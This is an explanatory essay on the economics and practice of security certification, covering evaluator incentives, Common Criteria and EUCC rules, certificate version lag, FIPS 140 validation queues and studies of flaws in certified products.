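How hard an evaluator looks for flaws depends partly on what the evaluator gains by finding them. An insurer that pays for burglaries wants to know if a lock is weak, while a laboratory that depends on fees from lock makers may prefer not to find out. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Ross Anderson says the fundamental problem of evaluation is that one party builds the protection and another relies on it.

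### Three ways to pay for an evaluation

| | Relying party evaluates | Vendor selects a laboratory | Hostile review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Insurers' laboratories, the NSA under the Orange Book | ITSEC, the Common Criteria | NASA's checks on code for crewed space flight |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The relying party | The vendor, from a list of licensed laboratories | The relying party |
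| Who pays | The relying party | The vendor | The relying party, for each flaw |
| Who loses if the product fails | The relying party | The buyer or the buyer's customers | The relying party |

Insurers' laboratories are a less pure example than the table suggests, because according to *Assurance and Sustainability* they get much of their income from testing fees.

An evaluator who works for the relying party has little reason to hide a flaw, but also little reason to hurry. Vendors waited two or three years for the NSA to evaluate their products. A vendor that selects its own laboratory can get an answer sooner, but it can also look for the least demanding laboratory.

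In hostile review, evaluators earn more when they find more flaws. Anderson describes a programme called independent verification and validation, which the US Department of Energy set up for nuclear weapons systems and NASA later adopted. The government hired a competitor of the company that had built the system and paid it a bonus for every bug it found. For nuclear command and control, Sandia National Laboratories and the NSA competed to find bugs in each other's designs. Anderson suggests that other buyers hire several experts and give repeat business to the one who most visibly finds bugs and improves the design.

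A bonus per bug gives reviewers a reason to report trivial flaws as well as serious ones. It also pays for only a limited amount of searching. In a large program, the chance that the next test reveals something falls as *k*/*t*, so a reviewer paid only in bonuses will stop when the expected bonus from another hour's work is less than an hour's wages. To get twice as many hours, the buyer has to double the bonus.

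### How a vendor chooses its certifier

A vendor that can choose its certifier won't always choose the most lenient one, because a certificate nobody believes doesn't help sales. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this trade-off for anyone who has to persuade buyers that an idea or product is worthwhile. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) sets out the basic version of the analysis with three quantities.

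The buyer's benefit is *U* = *a* + *b* + *c*. Everybody knows *a*, the product's apparent strength compared with the alternatives. At the start nobody knows *b*, its hidden quality. The vendor decides *c*, the concessions it makes to buyers, such as a lower price, and larger concessions reduce its profit π(*c*). Buyers buy only if they expect *U* to be at least zero. The game has three stages:

1. The vendor chooses a concession and a certifier. Certifiers differ in their friendliness α, the weight they give to the vendor's profit compared with the buyer's benefit.
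2. The certifier examines the product, learns *b*, and endorses the product if *a* + *b* + *c* + απ(*c*) ≥ 0. If α is zero, it endorses only products that benefit buyers. A friendlier certifier also endorses some that harm them.
3. Buyers see the endorsement but not *b*. They work out the average *b* of the products that such a certifier would endorse, and buy if that average plus *a* and *c* is at least zero.

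The vendor wants to maximize the profit from an endorsement multiplied by the chance of getting it. A friendlier certifier raises that chance but makes the endorsement less convincing, so the vendor picks about the friendliest certifier that buyers will still believe.

Suppose that *b* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 and that the vendor makes no concessions. For a product with *a* = −2, buyers need endorsed products to have an average *b* of 2. The certifier can meet that average by endorsing every product with *b* above −6, which gives the vendor an 80% chance of success. If *a* is −8, the average has to be 8, so the certifier must reject every product with *b* below 6, and the vendor's chance falls to 20%. In both cases half of the endorsed products leave the buyer worse off, but buyers accept that risk because the gains from the other half offset the losses.

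Competition can therefore raise or lower standards. Strong rival products lower *a*, so the vendor needs a tougher certifier or must concede more. But a wide choice of certifiers lets the vendor of an attractive product find one exactly as lenient as buyers will tolerate. Lerner and Tirole concluded that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation makes matters worse for attractive ones. Using a related model, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found in *Certifying New Technologies* that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

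Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. As the theory predicts, organisations that were friendlier to the companies sponsoring a technology demanded fewer concessions from them, and the pattern was clearer in fields with many competing organisations. These organisations deal mostly with patents and compatibility, so the result is only indirect evidence about security laboratories.

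The model also depends on buyers knowing how lenient each certifier is and being free to ignore its endorsement. The Common Criteria weaken both conditions. Member countries recognise one another's certificates within agreed limits, and many government and bank buyers must choose a certified product whatever they think of the laboratory. A vendor loses nothing by choosing a lenient certifier if buyers can't tell it from a strict one.

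Anderson wrote in 2020 that rigour varied between countries. People in the industry generally considered German evaluations almost impossibly difficult and Dutch ones somewhere in the middle, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories be lenient with vendors. A German evaluation might cost three times as much as a Hungarian one. He added that nobody inside the system could say this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. He gave no figures on how many products passed in each country.

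### Trust seals on websites

Measuring whether certificates go to the wrong products is difficult because somebody has to test both certified and uncertified ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) did this for websites. Companies such as TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal that a site could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman compared these companies' membership lists with results from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems tested about half a million popular sites. The systems entered a fresh e-mail address in each form and counted the junk mail that followed. They also used a separate virtual computer to install the programs a site offered, then scanned it for spyware.

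| Group | Sites tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, because sites with something to hide gain most from a seal and TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves. The seal was still associated with untrustworthiness when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests.

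TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The share of members that were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests also rose, from none of the 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Early members with good reputations may have made the seal valuable to less reputable companies that joined later.

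TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if that is true, it doesn't rebut the comparison, since a site can rewrite its privacy policy and still send hundreds of e-mails a week. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules for this seal did not restrict in the same way. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged this and argued that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

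The stricter BBBOnLine seal looks better in the table, but with only three untrustworthy members the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the seal was negative, though again not statistically significant. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, built up a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants. A Common Criteria evaluation costs far more than a web seal and involves much more testing, so the size of Edelman's effect doesn't apply to it, though in both cases the applicant pays the examiner.

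### The PIN terminals

In late 2007 Anderson and colleagues at Cambridge found that they could defeat several models of the terminals where shoppers enter their PINs. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson published the attacks in May 2008. The protection profile for these terminals required them to detect a PIN-tapping device with high probability, or to respond automatically so that it did no harm. But the Ingenico i3300, which they defeated with a paper clip, had a compartment at the back big enough to hide such a device. With the PIN and the card details, a thief could copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in cash machines that didn't yet read chips. Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson wrote in *How Certification Systems Fail* that criminals were carrying out similar attacks on this terminal before the Cambridge paper appeared.

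A licensed laboratory had evaluated the i3300, but no government body had reviewed its work. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran its own scheme using Common Criteria laboratories and called the devices it approved "Common Criteria evaluated". Only a government-backed certification body could make a device "certified", but some vendors used that word anyway, and few shoppers or shopkeepers would notice the difference. Without a government review, nobody in government could threaten the laboratory's licence, and outsiders didn't know the laboratory's name.

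The researchers reported the flaws to Visa, APACS, the vendors and GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain. They argued that the whole approval system had failed, not just the laboratories, and asked what Visa and GCHQ would do about it. According to Anderson, neither did anything. Visa, which had certified the devices under its own scheme, refused to withdraw its certification. The government replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it, so it wasn't the government's problem. Vendors could go on describing a defective terminal as "evaluated" as long as they didn't claim it was certified.

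Anderson also believed that no device could meet the protection profile. If he was right, even a properly supervised laboratory could have passed a terminal only by overlooking the requirement. Government review might have caught this, but the case mainly shows what happens without such review. It is therefore weaker evidence against the official scheme than against the banks' imitation of it.

### From the bank to its customer

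Suppose somebody withdraws £500 from a customer's account with her PIN, and she tells the bank it wasn't her. The bank replies that experts have certified the cards and terminals, so a thief could not have obtained the PIN from them, and she must have been careless with it or be lying. The bank is using a certificate that was supposed to describe a machine as evidence about her conduct, but its records would look the same if a criminal had intercepted the PIN in a shop.

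Murdoch, Bond and Anderson had dealt with disputes in which banks asked courts and adjudicators to rely on certification but frequently did not disclose the evaluation reports. Without the report, the customer's expert can't check whether the evaluation covered the attack she suspects. The Ware report did not have to address this problem because a single department was responsible for the computer and its secrets. In a payment system, responsibility is divided among banks, card companies, vendors and customers, and after a fraud one of them has to take the blame.

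A certificate may also make the evidence harder to get. Anderson gives the example of a victim of a forged digital signature. If the product had no certificate, she could reasonably hope that a court would order the vendor to release its full documentation to her experts. A judge may be much less willing to order this if the product has a Common Criteria certificate. Anderson cites no ruling on this point, so the effect is plausible but not established.

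If a bank can pass the loss on, it has less reason to ask whether an evaluation was any good. Its managers mainly need a certificate that shows they took reasonable care, which is why Anderson calls such schemes a "liability shield". Certifiers face little risk themselves. The Common Criteria don't deal with liability, and TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its seal. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligence in their worst mistakes, which would give them a reason to turn away some paying customers. The Cambridge researchers suggested that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory and the level of evaluation when people other than the system's owner must rely on the certificate.

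### Who supervises the laboratories

Government review is the main protection against lenient laboratories, and a laboratory that repeatedly does poor work can lose its licence. But Murdoch, Bond and Anderson knew of no laboratory that had lost one by 2012, and Anderson wrote in 2020 that it had never happened. This record is not reassuring, because the three researchers also knew of laboratories that had complained that their high standards lost them business.

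The supervisor may also want a particular result. Anderson describes a trial of encryption software for Britain's National Health Service, in which GCHQ favoured products that let the authorities recover users' keys. A Danish product without this feature cost £3,000 and worked, while a British product with it cost £100,000 and produced nothing usable. A company with an evaluation licence then assessed the trial and reported the reverse. Anderson suspected that the company wrote either what GCHQ told it to write or what it thought GCHQ wanted to read. This is the account of a critic who took part in the dispute, but a laboratory that needs an agency's licence has a reason to please that agency.

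The European Commission has made supervision more demanding under the EUCC. To evaluate products at the "high" level, a laboratory needs authorisation from a national authority, which interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. The authority must withdraw the authorisation if the laboratory no longer meets the conditions. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the authority identifies the certificates that may be affected and can have a different laboratory retest the products. The authority must also consider complaints, which partly answers Anderson's 2001 objection that a practitioner with solid evidence of a laboratory's incompetence had no usable way to get it removed.

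Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates undergo peer assessment at least every five years. The assessors normally visit in person, and in specialised fields such as smartcards they also assess the laboratories and interview the evaluators. ENISA publishes the report if no faults remain. Otherwise, the European group that oversees the scheme may publish a negative opinion.

National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen according to risk. If the choice were random, a five-year certificate would have a little less than a one in five chance of being checked during its life. The body that issued the certificate carries out the check with help from the laboratory that did the original evaluation, so both are reviewing their own work. Vendors that apply for certification promise not to advertise a product as certified before they have the certificate,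 but this promise binds no one else, and it would not have stopped APACS from calling terminals "evaluated".

### Britain's withdrawal and Anderson's verdict

Britain, where laboratories had evaluated products since the days of ITSEC, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Anderson mentions this right after writing that companies and countries had undermined the scheme by gaming it, but he doesn't say that Britain stopped because of the gaming.

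In 2008 Anderson compared a Common Criteria evaluation to a rubber crutch, which has all sorts of uses as long as nobody puts serious weight on it. He had taken part in about half a dozen disputes involving the Criteria, and their approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them, though he admitted this might be because people called him only when something had gone wrong. He also speculated that intelligence agencies might gain from approving weak products, since a flaw would expose more foreigners than citizens. He described this as the view of a hard-bitten cynic and gave no example of an agency doing it.

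He gave a more mixed account in 2020, writing that a committee of officials from European intelligence agencies, which he called an informal cartel, had for a while kept evaluations of smartcards and similar devices honest. Those officials had the expertise to judge a laboratory's work, unlike the shopkeepers and cardholders who relied on the PIN terminals.

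## Patches and new versions: why certificates describe older products

Even a strict laboratory examines only one version of a product in one configuration. The vendor keeps adding features and fixing flaws during the evaluation, so customers may already be running a different version when the certificate arrives.

### How far a certificate falls behind

Suppose an evaluation takes *E* months and the vendor releases a new version every *R* months. If the laboratory starts with the newest version, the certified version is (*E* + *t*)/*R* versions behind *t* months after the certificate is issued. With a 12-month evaluation and a new version every three months, the certified version is four versions behind on the first day and 24 behind when a five-year certificate expires.

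| Time between releases | Releases behind on the first day | Releases behind after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | 72 |
| Three months | 4 | 24 |
| One year | 1 | 6 |
| Three years | 0.3 | 2 |

This is one reason certification suits a smartcard chip, which its maker may sell unchanged for years, better than an operating system with monthly patches. The formula also shows that faster evaluation does little to keep an old certificate current. If the laboratory needed six months instead of 12, the certified version of a product with quarterly releases would still be 22 releases behind after five years.

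A vendor could start a new evaluation as soon as the last one ended. With the same figures, it would pay for a full evaluation every year, and its latest certified version would always be four to eight releases behind. The newest release can have a certificate only if the evaluation takes less time than the gap between releases. Even then, a two-week evaluation of a monthly release would leave customers without a certified current version for half of every month.

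The Vectra Platform, which monitors company networks for signs of attack, is a recent example. Release 9.3 became available to all customers on 7 August 2025, according to Vectra AI's *v9.3 Release Notes (QUX)* (2025). The laboratory atsec tested it in Stockholm that autumn, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body, certified it on 11 February 2026. The certificate applies only to release 9.3.0-13-36, according to CSEC's *Certification Report Vectra Platform* (2026). But Vectra AI's *2025 QUX Release Notes* (2025) already included release 9.7, and its *2026 QUX Release Notes* (2026) list release 9.12 on 8 June 2026, so the version number advanced by nine in ten months. The certificate runs until February 2031, and its entry in the public database sec-certs, *Vectra Platform*, lists no maintenance updates. If releases continue at that pace, the certified version will be about 60 releases behind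 the latest one when the certificate ends.

The certified configuration also has no connection to outside networks, so its owner has to update it by hand. Between releases, Vectra AI's online update service gives its users better methods of detecting attacks. An owner of the certified configuration gets them only by installing a newer release, which the certificate doesn't cover. The security features that CSEC lists as evaluated include logging, encryption and administrator logins, but not the detection of attacks.

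### The patch or the certificate

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the certified firewall and the vendor releases a patch. The owner can install the patch and run a version that nobody has certified, or keep the certified version, which has a flaw that attackers now know about.

Patching is usually safer. A small repair leaves most of the program as the laboratory examined it, so most of the evidence still applies. But the certificate matches only the unpatched firewall, which has a publicly known vulnerability.

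An owner who is free to choose will probably install the patch, but rules that require certified products can discourage this. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes how the approval process of the time compelled hospitals to keep their PCs in an obsolete and unsafe configuration. Attackers used these PCs in what Ross Anderson calls the first real distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic, so the rule harmed the target as well as the hospitals.

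American agencies faced a similar rule from July 2002. They had to buy evaluated products for national security systems, but could ask to defer compliance if those products lacked the most current technology. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked agencies about their experience for its report *Information Assurance* (2006). Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 reported that the products on the official list were not the current versions, and seven reported that they could not find the kind of product they needed. Fifteen nevertheless reported benefits, mainly help with buying decisions and more thorough documentation.

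A manager who delays a patch risks an attack that may never come, but installing it may break a rule that an auditor can easily check. Anderson advises buyers to ask vendors which vulnerabilities people have found since the evaluation, and to get the answer in writing. The manager would then at least know the reported risks of keeping the certified version.

### What evaluations cost and how long they take

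The reported length of an evaluation depends on who measures it. GAO found that vendors counted from their decision to seek a certificate until they received it, while laboratories counted from the signing of the contract until the end of testing. The laboratories told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin.

An official of the American scheme, answering critics of its cost, gave these ranges in its early years:

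| Level | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | 4 to 6 months | $100,000 to $170,000 |
| EAL4 | 1 to 2 years | $300,000 to $750,000 |

Daniel Kent, an engineering director in federal sales at the network equipment maker Cisco, told a reporter that approval commonly took 10 to 18 months and should take no more than six. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), Kent added that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Cisco would have gained from faster approval, but Kent's range overlaps with the official's.

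Shortages of government staff added to the delay. In the 2005 fiscal year, the American scheme lost about ten of the validators who checked the laboratories' work, and new ones needed 12 to 24 months of training. Meanwhile, the number of products in evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

Evaluations are still slow and expensive. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson estimated in 2020 that a start-up selling hardware security modules, devices that hold cryptographic keys, would need several million euros and several years for certification. The Vectra Platform needed only EAL2 with a basic requirement for handling flaws. Its vendor applied before CSEC revised its procedures in March 2025, so the project took at least ten months, and a certificate number from 2023 suggests it took much longer. Release 9.3 did not appear until August 2025, so the vendor probably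 switched to a newer version during the project. Switching reduces the lag, because *E* then runs only from the last switch, but the laboratory may have to repeat some work.

The organisers of the annual International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) advertised a 2026 workshop by calling certification the place "where good products go to slow down". They were promoting a remedy and so had a reason to exaggerate, but they expected vendors to recognise the complaint.

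### The queue for cryptographic modules

A similar delay affects FIPS 140, the American and Canadian scheme that certified the IBM 4758. It covers cryptographic modules, such as chips and software libraries that encrypt data. A laboratory tests the module and sends its report to the two governments, whose reviewers must approve it. Any wait for a reviewer adds to *E*.

The wait for FIPS validation has been a problem for years. According to SafeLogic's *The Post Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*, it grew from about seven and a half months in May 2013 to ten months by that autumn. A new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, made the wait worse. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reported that only 19 modules completed validation under it between 2022 and February 2024. The governments then offered provisional validation to modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024.

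In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and only seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. The programme had about 15 people. It planned to give simpler modules a more limited review, reduce the wait to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

The list first grew to 295 modules in late June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). By 23 November it had shrunk to 183, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Modules In Process List* (2026). That list named 174 modules, of which only 12 were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of the 12 had joined the queue since late October. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been there since 2025, possibly because a laboratory must pay a fee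 before the review starts. About 50 modules were back with the laboratories, which had to respond to reviewers' comments.

These figures replace the two-year wait given in ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, although its estimate that validation can easily cost $200,000 or more may still hold. Validation continues after a module leaves the queue. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that SafeLogic's new module had reached the reviewers on 19 May. Six months later, they were still working through comments on it.

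More reviewers can shorten a queue, but customers still need a validation for each new version. The November list includes five modules for Ubuntu 22.04, which was released in April 2022, though some may be updates of modules validated earlier. Anderson wrote in 2020 that neither FIPS 140 nor the Common Criteria could cope with monthly patches, and that of the available standards, only the payment card industry's could.

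### Extending a certificate to a changed product

The Common Criteria deals with version lag mainly through assurance continuity, which lets a vendor extend a certificate to a changed product without a full new evaluation. Under the European Commission's rules for the EUCC, as amended in December 2024, the vendor writes an impact analysis that describes each change, identifies the evidence it affects, and gives the vendor's conclusion about its effect on assurance. The certification body checks the analysis and decides whether the changes are minor or major.

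If the changes to a certified product are minor, the old certificate stays in place and ENISA publishes a maintenance report. If they are major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any results that still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate if the product passes.

The maintenance report must describe the changes and the affected evidence, but it does not have to include the vendor's conclusions about assurance. A buyer may therefore learn that the vendor replaced the firewall's login code, but not why the vendor and the certification body considered the change harmless. The rules also do not require a laboratory to test a minor change.

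A small change can account for a large share of the risk. Suppose that 99% of a program has had 10,000 hours of testing and that a new 1% has had 100 hours. By the *k*/*t* rule, with *k* proportional to the amount of code, the new 1% contributes about as much to the failure rate as all the rest. A certification body therefore has to consider what the new code does and how thoroughly it has been tested, as well as the size of the change.

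The paperwork also limits how often vendors can use the procedure. A chip maker that changes its product once a year might manage five impact analyses during a certificate's life. A vendor that patches monthly would need 60, and the certification body would have to make a decision on each one.

The EUCC also provides for re-assessment of an unchanged product. The laboratory repeats the parts of the evaluation that new attacks could affect, especially the vulnerability analysis. This would catch the firewall flaw whose score fell from 32 to 9 after publication. The vendor can request a re-assessment, and the certification body can decide on its own to have a review done if it has good reason.

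### Approving the way a vendor patches

Vendors can also add a flaw-remediation requirement to an evaluation. The Common Criteria have three grades of it, none of which is part of any EAL. The lowest grade requires the vendor to track reported flaws and have a way to tell users about corrections. At the middle grade, the vendor must also give users a way to report flaws and must take precautions against repairs that introduce new ones. The highest grade adds timely responses and automatic delivery of corrections to registered users.

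Evaluators check these procedures but not the patches later produced under them. The Vectra certificate includes the lowest grade, so buyers know the vendor has a procedure for repairing flaws, but the certificate covers only one release and excludes the repaired product.

ISO/IEC TS 9569, a technical specification from 2023, adds requirements for how the vendor develops and releases patches and for the mechanism that installs them, so that a laboratory can examine both during the original evaluation. Under similar rules in the EUCC, a vendor whose patch procedure passed the evaluation can release three kinds of patch without waiting for a new certificate, but must act within five working days.

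| Purpose of the patch | What the vendor must do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| To change functions outside the target of evaluation | Report it to the certification body | The certificate stays the same |
| To make a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review | The certification body updates the certificate as appropriate |
| To repair a confirmed flaw with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body starts its work while customers use the patch |

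The third kind gives customers an urgent repair while the laboratory is still examining it, which directly addresses the choice between patch and certificate. But if a flaw is not critical and its repair requires a major change, the vendor must go through the ordinary review. This could leave an opening for an attacker who combines several lesser flaws. The laboratory must also confirm that changes outside the target can't affect security inside it, which is easier for a chip with separate compartments than for an operating system.

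Certifiers and laboratories have begun to use these methods. The 2026 ICCC programme lists a talk by a BSI certifier and the head of a German laboratory on their experience with ISO/IEC TS 9569, including "surprises". A manager from the chip maker NXP spoke about moving from certifying before patching to managing risk over a product's life. Another speaker described growth in the use of flaw-remediation requirements. The programme is good evidence of interest and some practical use, but not of how quickly patches are approved or how many certificates include an approved patch procedure.

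### When somebody finds a flaw in a certified product

An approved patch procedure is useful only if the vendor looks for flaws and acts on them. The European Commission requires EUCC certificate holders to monitor reports about their products, publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, and analyse every potential vulnerability. Where the points method applies, the vendor uses it to calculate how strong an attacker would have to be to exploit the vulnerability, and compares the result with the level on the certificate.

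If only a stronger attacker could exploit the flaw, the certificate stands and the vendor keeps monitoring the flaw. If a weaker attacker could exploit it, the vendor must propose a repair and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no repair is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. These rules are much firmer than those for the British PIN terminals, whose approval Visa refused to withdraw.

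The certification body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a total of one year. During a suspension, the vendor must stop advertising the product as certified and tell its customers why the certificate was suspended, leaving out details that would help attackers. Customers then know there is a problem but may have no replacement ready.

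The vendor is still the first to judge whether a flaw affects its certificate. It has to send its analysis to the authorities only if it finds that the flaw probably does, although the certification body may ask for information at any time. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for the analysis, only a period appropriate to how serious the flaw is and how easily attackers could use it. A vendor that wants to protect its certificate therefore has some room to rate a flaw as harder to exploit than it is.

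Certification bodies have monitoring duties too, and must consider complaints and new information about vulnerabilities. Canada's scheme also monitors products after certification. One of its coordinators gave a talk on this, "Little Brother Is Watching", at the 2026 ICCC. Such checks would help most when a vendor has stopped maintaining a product but still has a valid certificate to show buyers.

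### Starting earlier and finishing sooner

A vendor can reduce the lag by starting the evaluation before it releases the product, as GAO found one vendor had done. If a 12-month evaluation started nine months before release, the certificate would come three months after release. This works only if the design is nearly final when the evaluation starts, because later changes could make some of the laboratory's results obsolete.

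In a fixed-time evaluation, the laboratory works for a set number of days and then reports what it has found, much as insurers' laboratories do with locks. France has run such a scheme since 2008, normally allowing 25 person-days, or 35 if the product uses cryptography. Germany's BSI also has one.

If a fixed-time evaluation took three months, the certified version of a product with quarterly releases would be one release behind on the day the certificate was issued, instead of four. After five years it would still be 21 behind. The evaluation is also shorter partly because evaluators spend less time searching for flaws. Twenty-five days is about 200 hours, so the flaws that would then contribute most to the remaining risk are those that take about 200 hours to find, and an attacker may well have that much time. This kind of evaluation can still be worthwhile for a cheap product that would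 otherwise have no independent examination, especially if the vendor repeats it for later versions.

### Certifying the update process instead

Some of these remedies already shift attention from the product to the vendor. Anderson went further in 2020, writing that assurance is increasingly about how long and how diligently the vendor will patch the system. He thought most people would find it quaint to consider a device secure because a laboratory tested it for $100,000 five years earlier.

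A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose that each month, updates add 10 flaws to a program and the vendor removes 5% of the existing ones. The number of flaws moves towards 200, where removals balance additions. A program that starts with 1,000 flaws and one that starts with none both approach that number, and after five years only about 5% of the initial gap between them remains. By then, the quality of the first version matters much less than the rates at which the vendor adds and removes flaws. Real programs are less regular, and Anderson warned in 2008 that nothing guarantees such a balance and that repeated changes can make code harder to maintain.

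Certifying the process would also remove the version lag, since a new release would not need its own certificate. But the quality of a process depends on people, so it can fall when they leave. Anderson made this point about the Capability Maturity Model, which rates software development teams. He argued that its ratings would mean more if teams lost them when their best people left or their skills became outdated, as a restaurant can lose its place in a guide. A five-year certificate for a process could become as misleading as one for an old version.

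The update process also gives attackers a target. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a back door in updates for Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised updates. Some customers escaped the back door because they were slow to update. A certifier would therefore have to examine how the vendor protects its development systems and signing keys, as well as how quickly it releases patches.

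Examining the product itself can also reveal problems that the vendor's process missed. American officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products, and that an evaluation led to two or three repairs on average. The officials were describing their own scheme and had no systematic records to support the figure, because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. But all four vendors that GAO asked confirmed that evaluators had found flaws in their products or documents.

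The case for replacing version certificates is therefore strongest for software that changes every month, and weak for a chip whose hardware nobody can patch. Even for software, a laboratory should probably examine the first version, because frequent patches may never correct a poor basic design. It could then test a sample of updates without notice, and measure how quickly the vendor repairs reported flaws and how many customers install the repairs. A vendor that became slow or careless would lose its certificate within months, instead of keeping it for the full five years.

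## What happened to certified products

Critics of the Common Criteria had mostly argued from single cases, such as Windows 2000 or the British PIN terminals. A research group at Masaryk University wanted figures for every certificate, so it built sec-certs, the database that also lists the Vectra certificate. The sec-certs results cover ordinary software and network equipment fairly well. For smartcard chips, which undergo the strictest evaluations, the best evidence still comes from a handful of attacks.

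### Matching certificates with published flaws

The official Common Criteria website lists certified products, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists security flaws, but neither records which flaws were later found in certified products. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that links the two. It collected 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them still valid, and the reports published with them. The vulnerability database lists the products each flaw affects by vendor, name and version. The program matched a product to a certificate only if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product's name was close enough to the certificate's title. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct.

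The program linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 certified products, or about 7% of the total. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified, and about 40% became public while the certificate was valid.

The program found an entry in the vulnerability database for only 684 certificates, so the 7% is not a failure rate. Roughly half of those 684 had at least one listed flaw, but that isn't a failure rate either, because a product often enters the database when somebody reports a flaw in it.

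The other 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public on the day of certification. Some laboratories probably passed products with known flaws, but other products may already have been patched. A vendor can repair a flaw without changing the part of the version number that the program compares, and the public documents often don't show whether a product includes a given patch.

Certified products had much the same kinds of flaws as other software. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory. Failure to check input and leaks of sensitive information came next. The eight most common kinds of flaws in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products. Evaluation may have reduced the number of flaws, but it did not eliminate any of the familiar kinds.

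### Higher levels and less severe flaws

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that met higher requirements had fewer or milder flaws. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of −1 would mean that products with higher requirements always had fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean there was no pattern. They counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid, and measured severity on the usual scale from 0 to 10.

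| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| How the vendor tracks versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| How much of the product that tracking covers | −0.07 | −0.35 |
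| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products certified to higher requirements therefore tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The researchers call the link with severity strong, which overstates it. Squaring the strongest correlation in the table, −0.35, gives about 0.12, so even that requirement accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the severity ranking.

The cause of the link is also unclear. The link is as strong for record-keeping of versions and changes as for vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators attack the product. One likely reason is that vendors buy these requirements in bundles, so a product with a high grade on one usually has high grades on the others, and their effects can't be separated in the figures. Vendors that aim for high levels may also already be more careful. A database program certified at EAL4 also differs in many ways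 from an office printer certified at EAL2, including how many people try to break it.

Products with flaw remediation, meaning their vendors had promised a procedure for handling reported flaws, instead had slightly more flaws, and more severe ones. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they could not have confirmed a positive one. If the pattern is real, it may be harmless, since a vendor with a good reporting procedure will probably publish more of its flaws.

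### Twenty-five updates

The updates that vendors publish under assurance continuity should show how the vendors dealt with flaws discovered after certification. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates for products with a flaw disclosed between the certificate and the update. All 25 contained some vulnerability analysis.

One update left the vulnerable feature in the product, but the feature was switched off by default and the vendor changed the manual to make sure customers left it off. Another update repaired three flaws three years after certification. All three had been public before the laboratory finished its work, so this product was certified with known flaws. Several other updates stated that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, and referred readers to the vendor's confidential impact analysis for the reasons.

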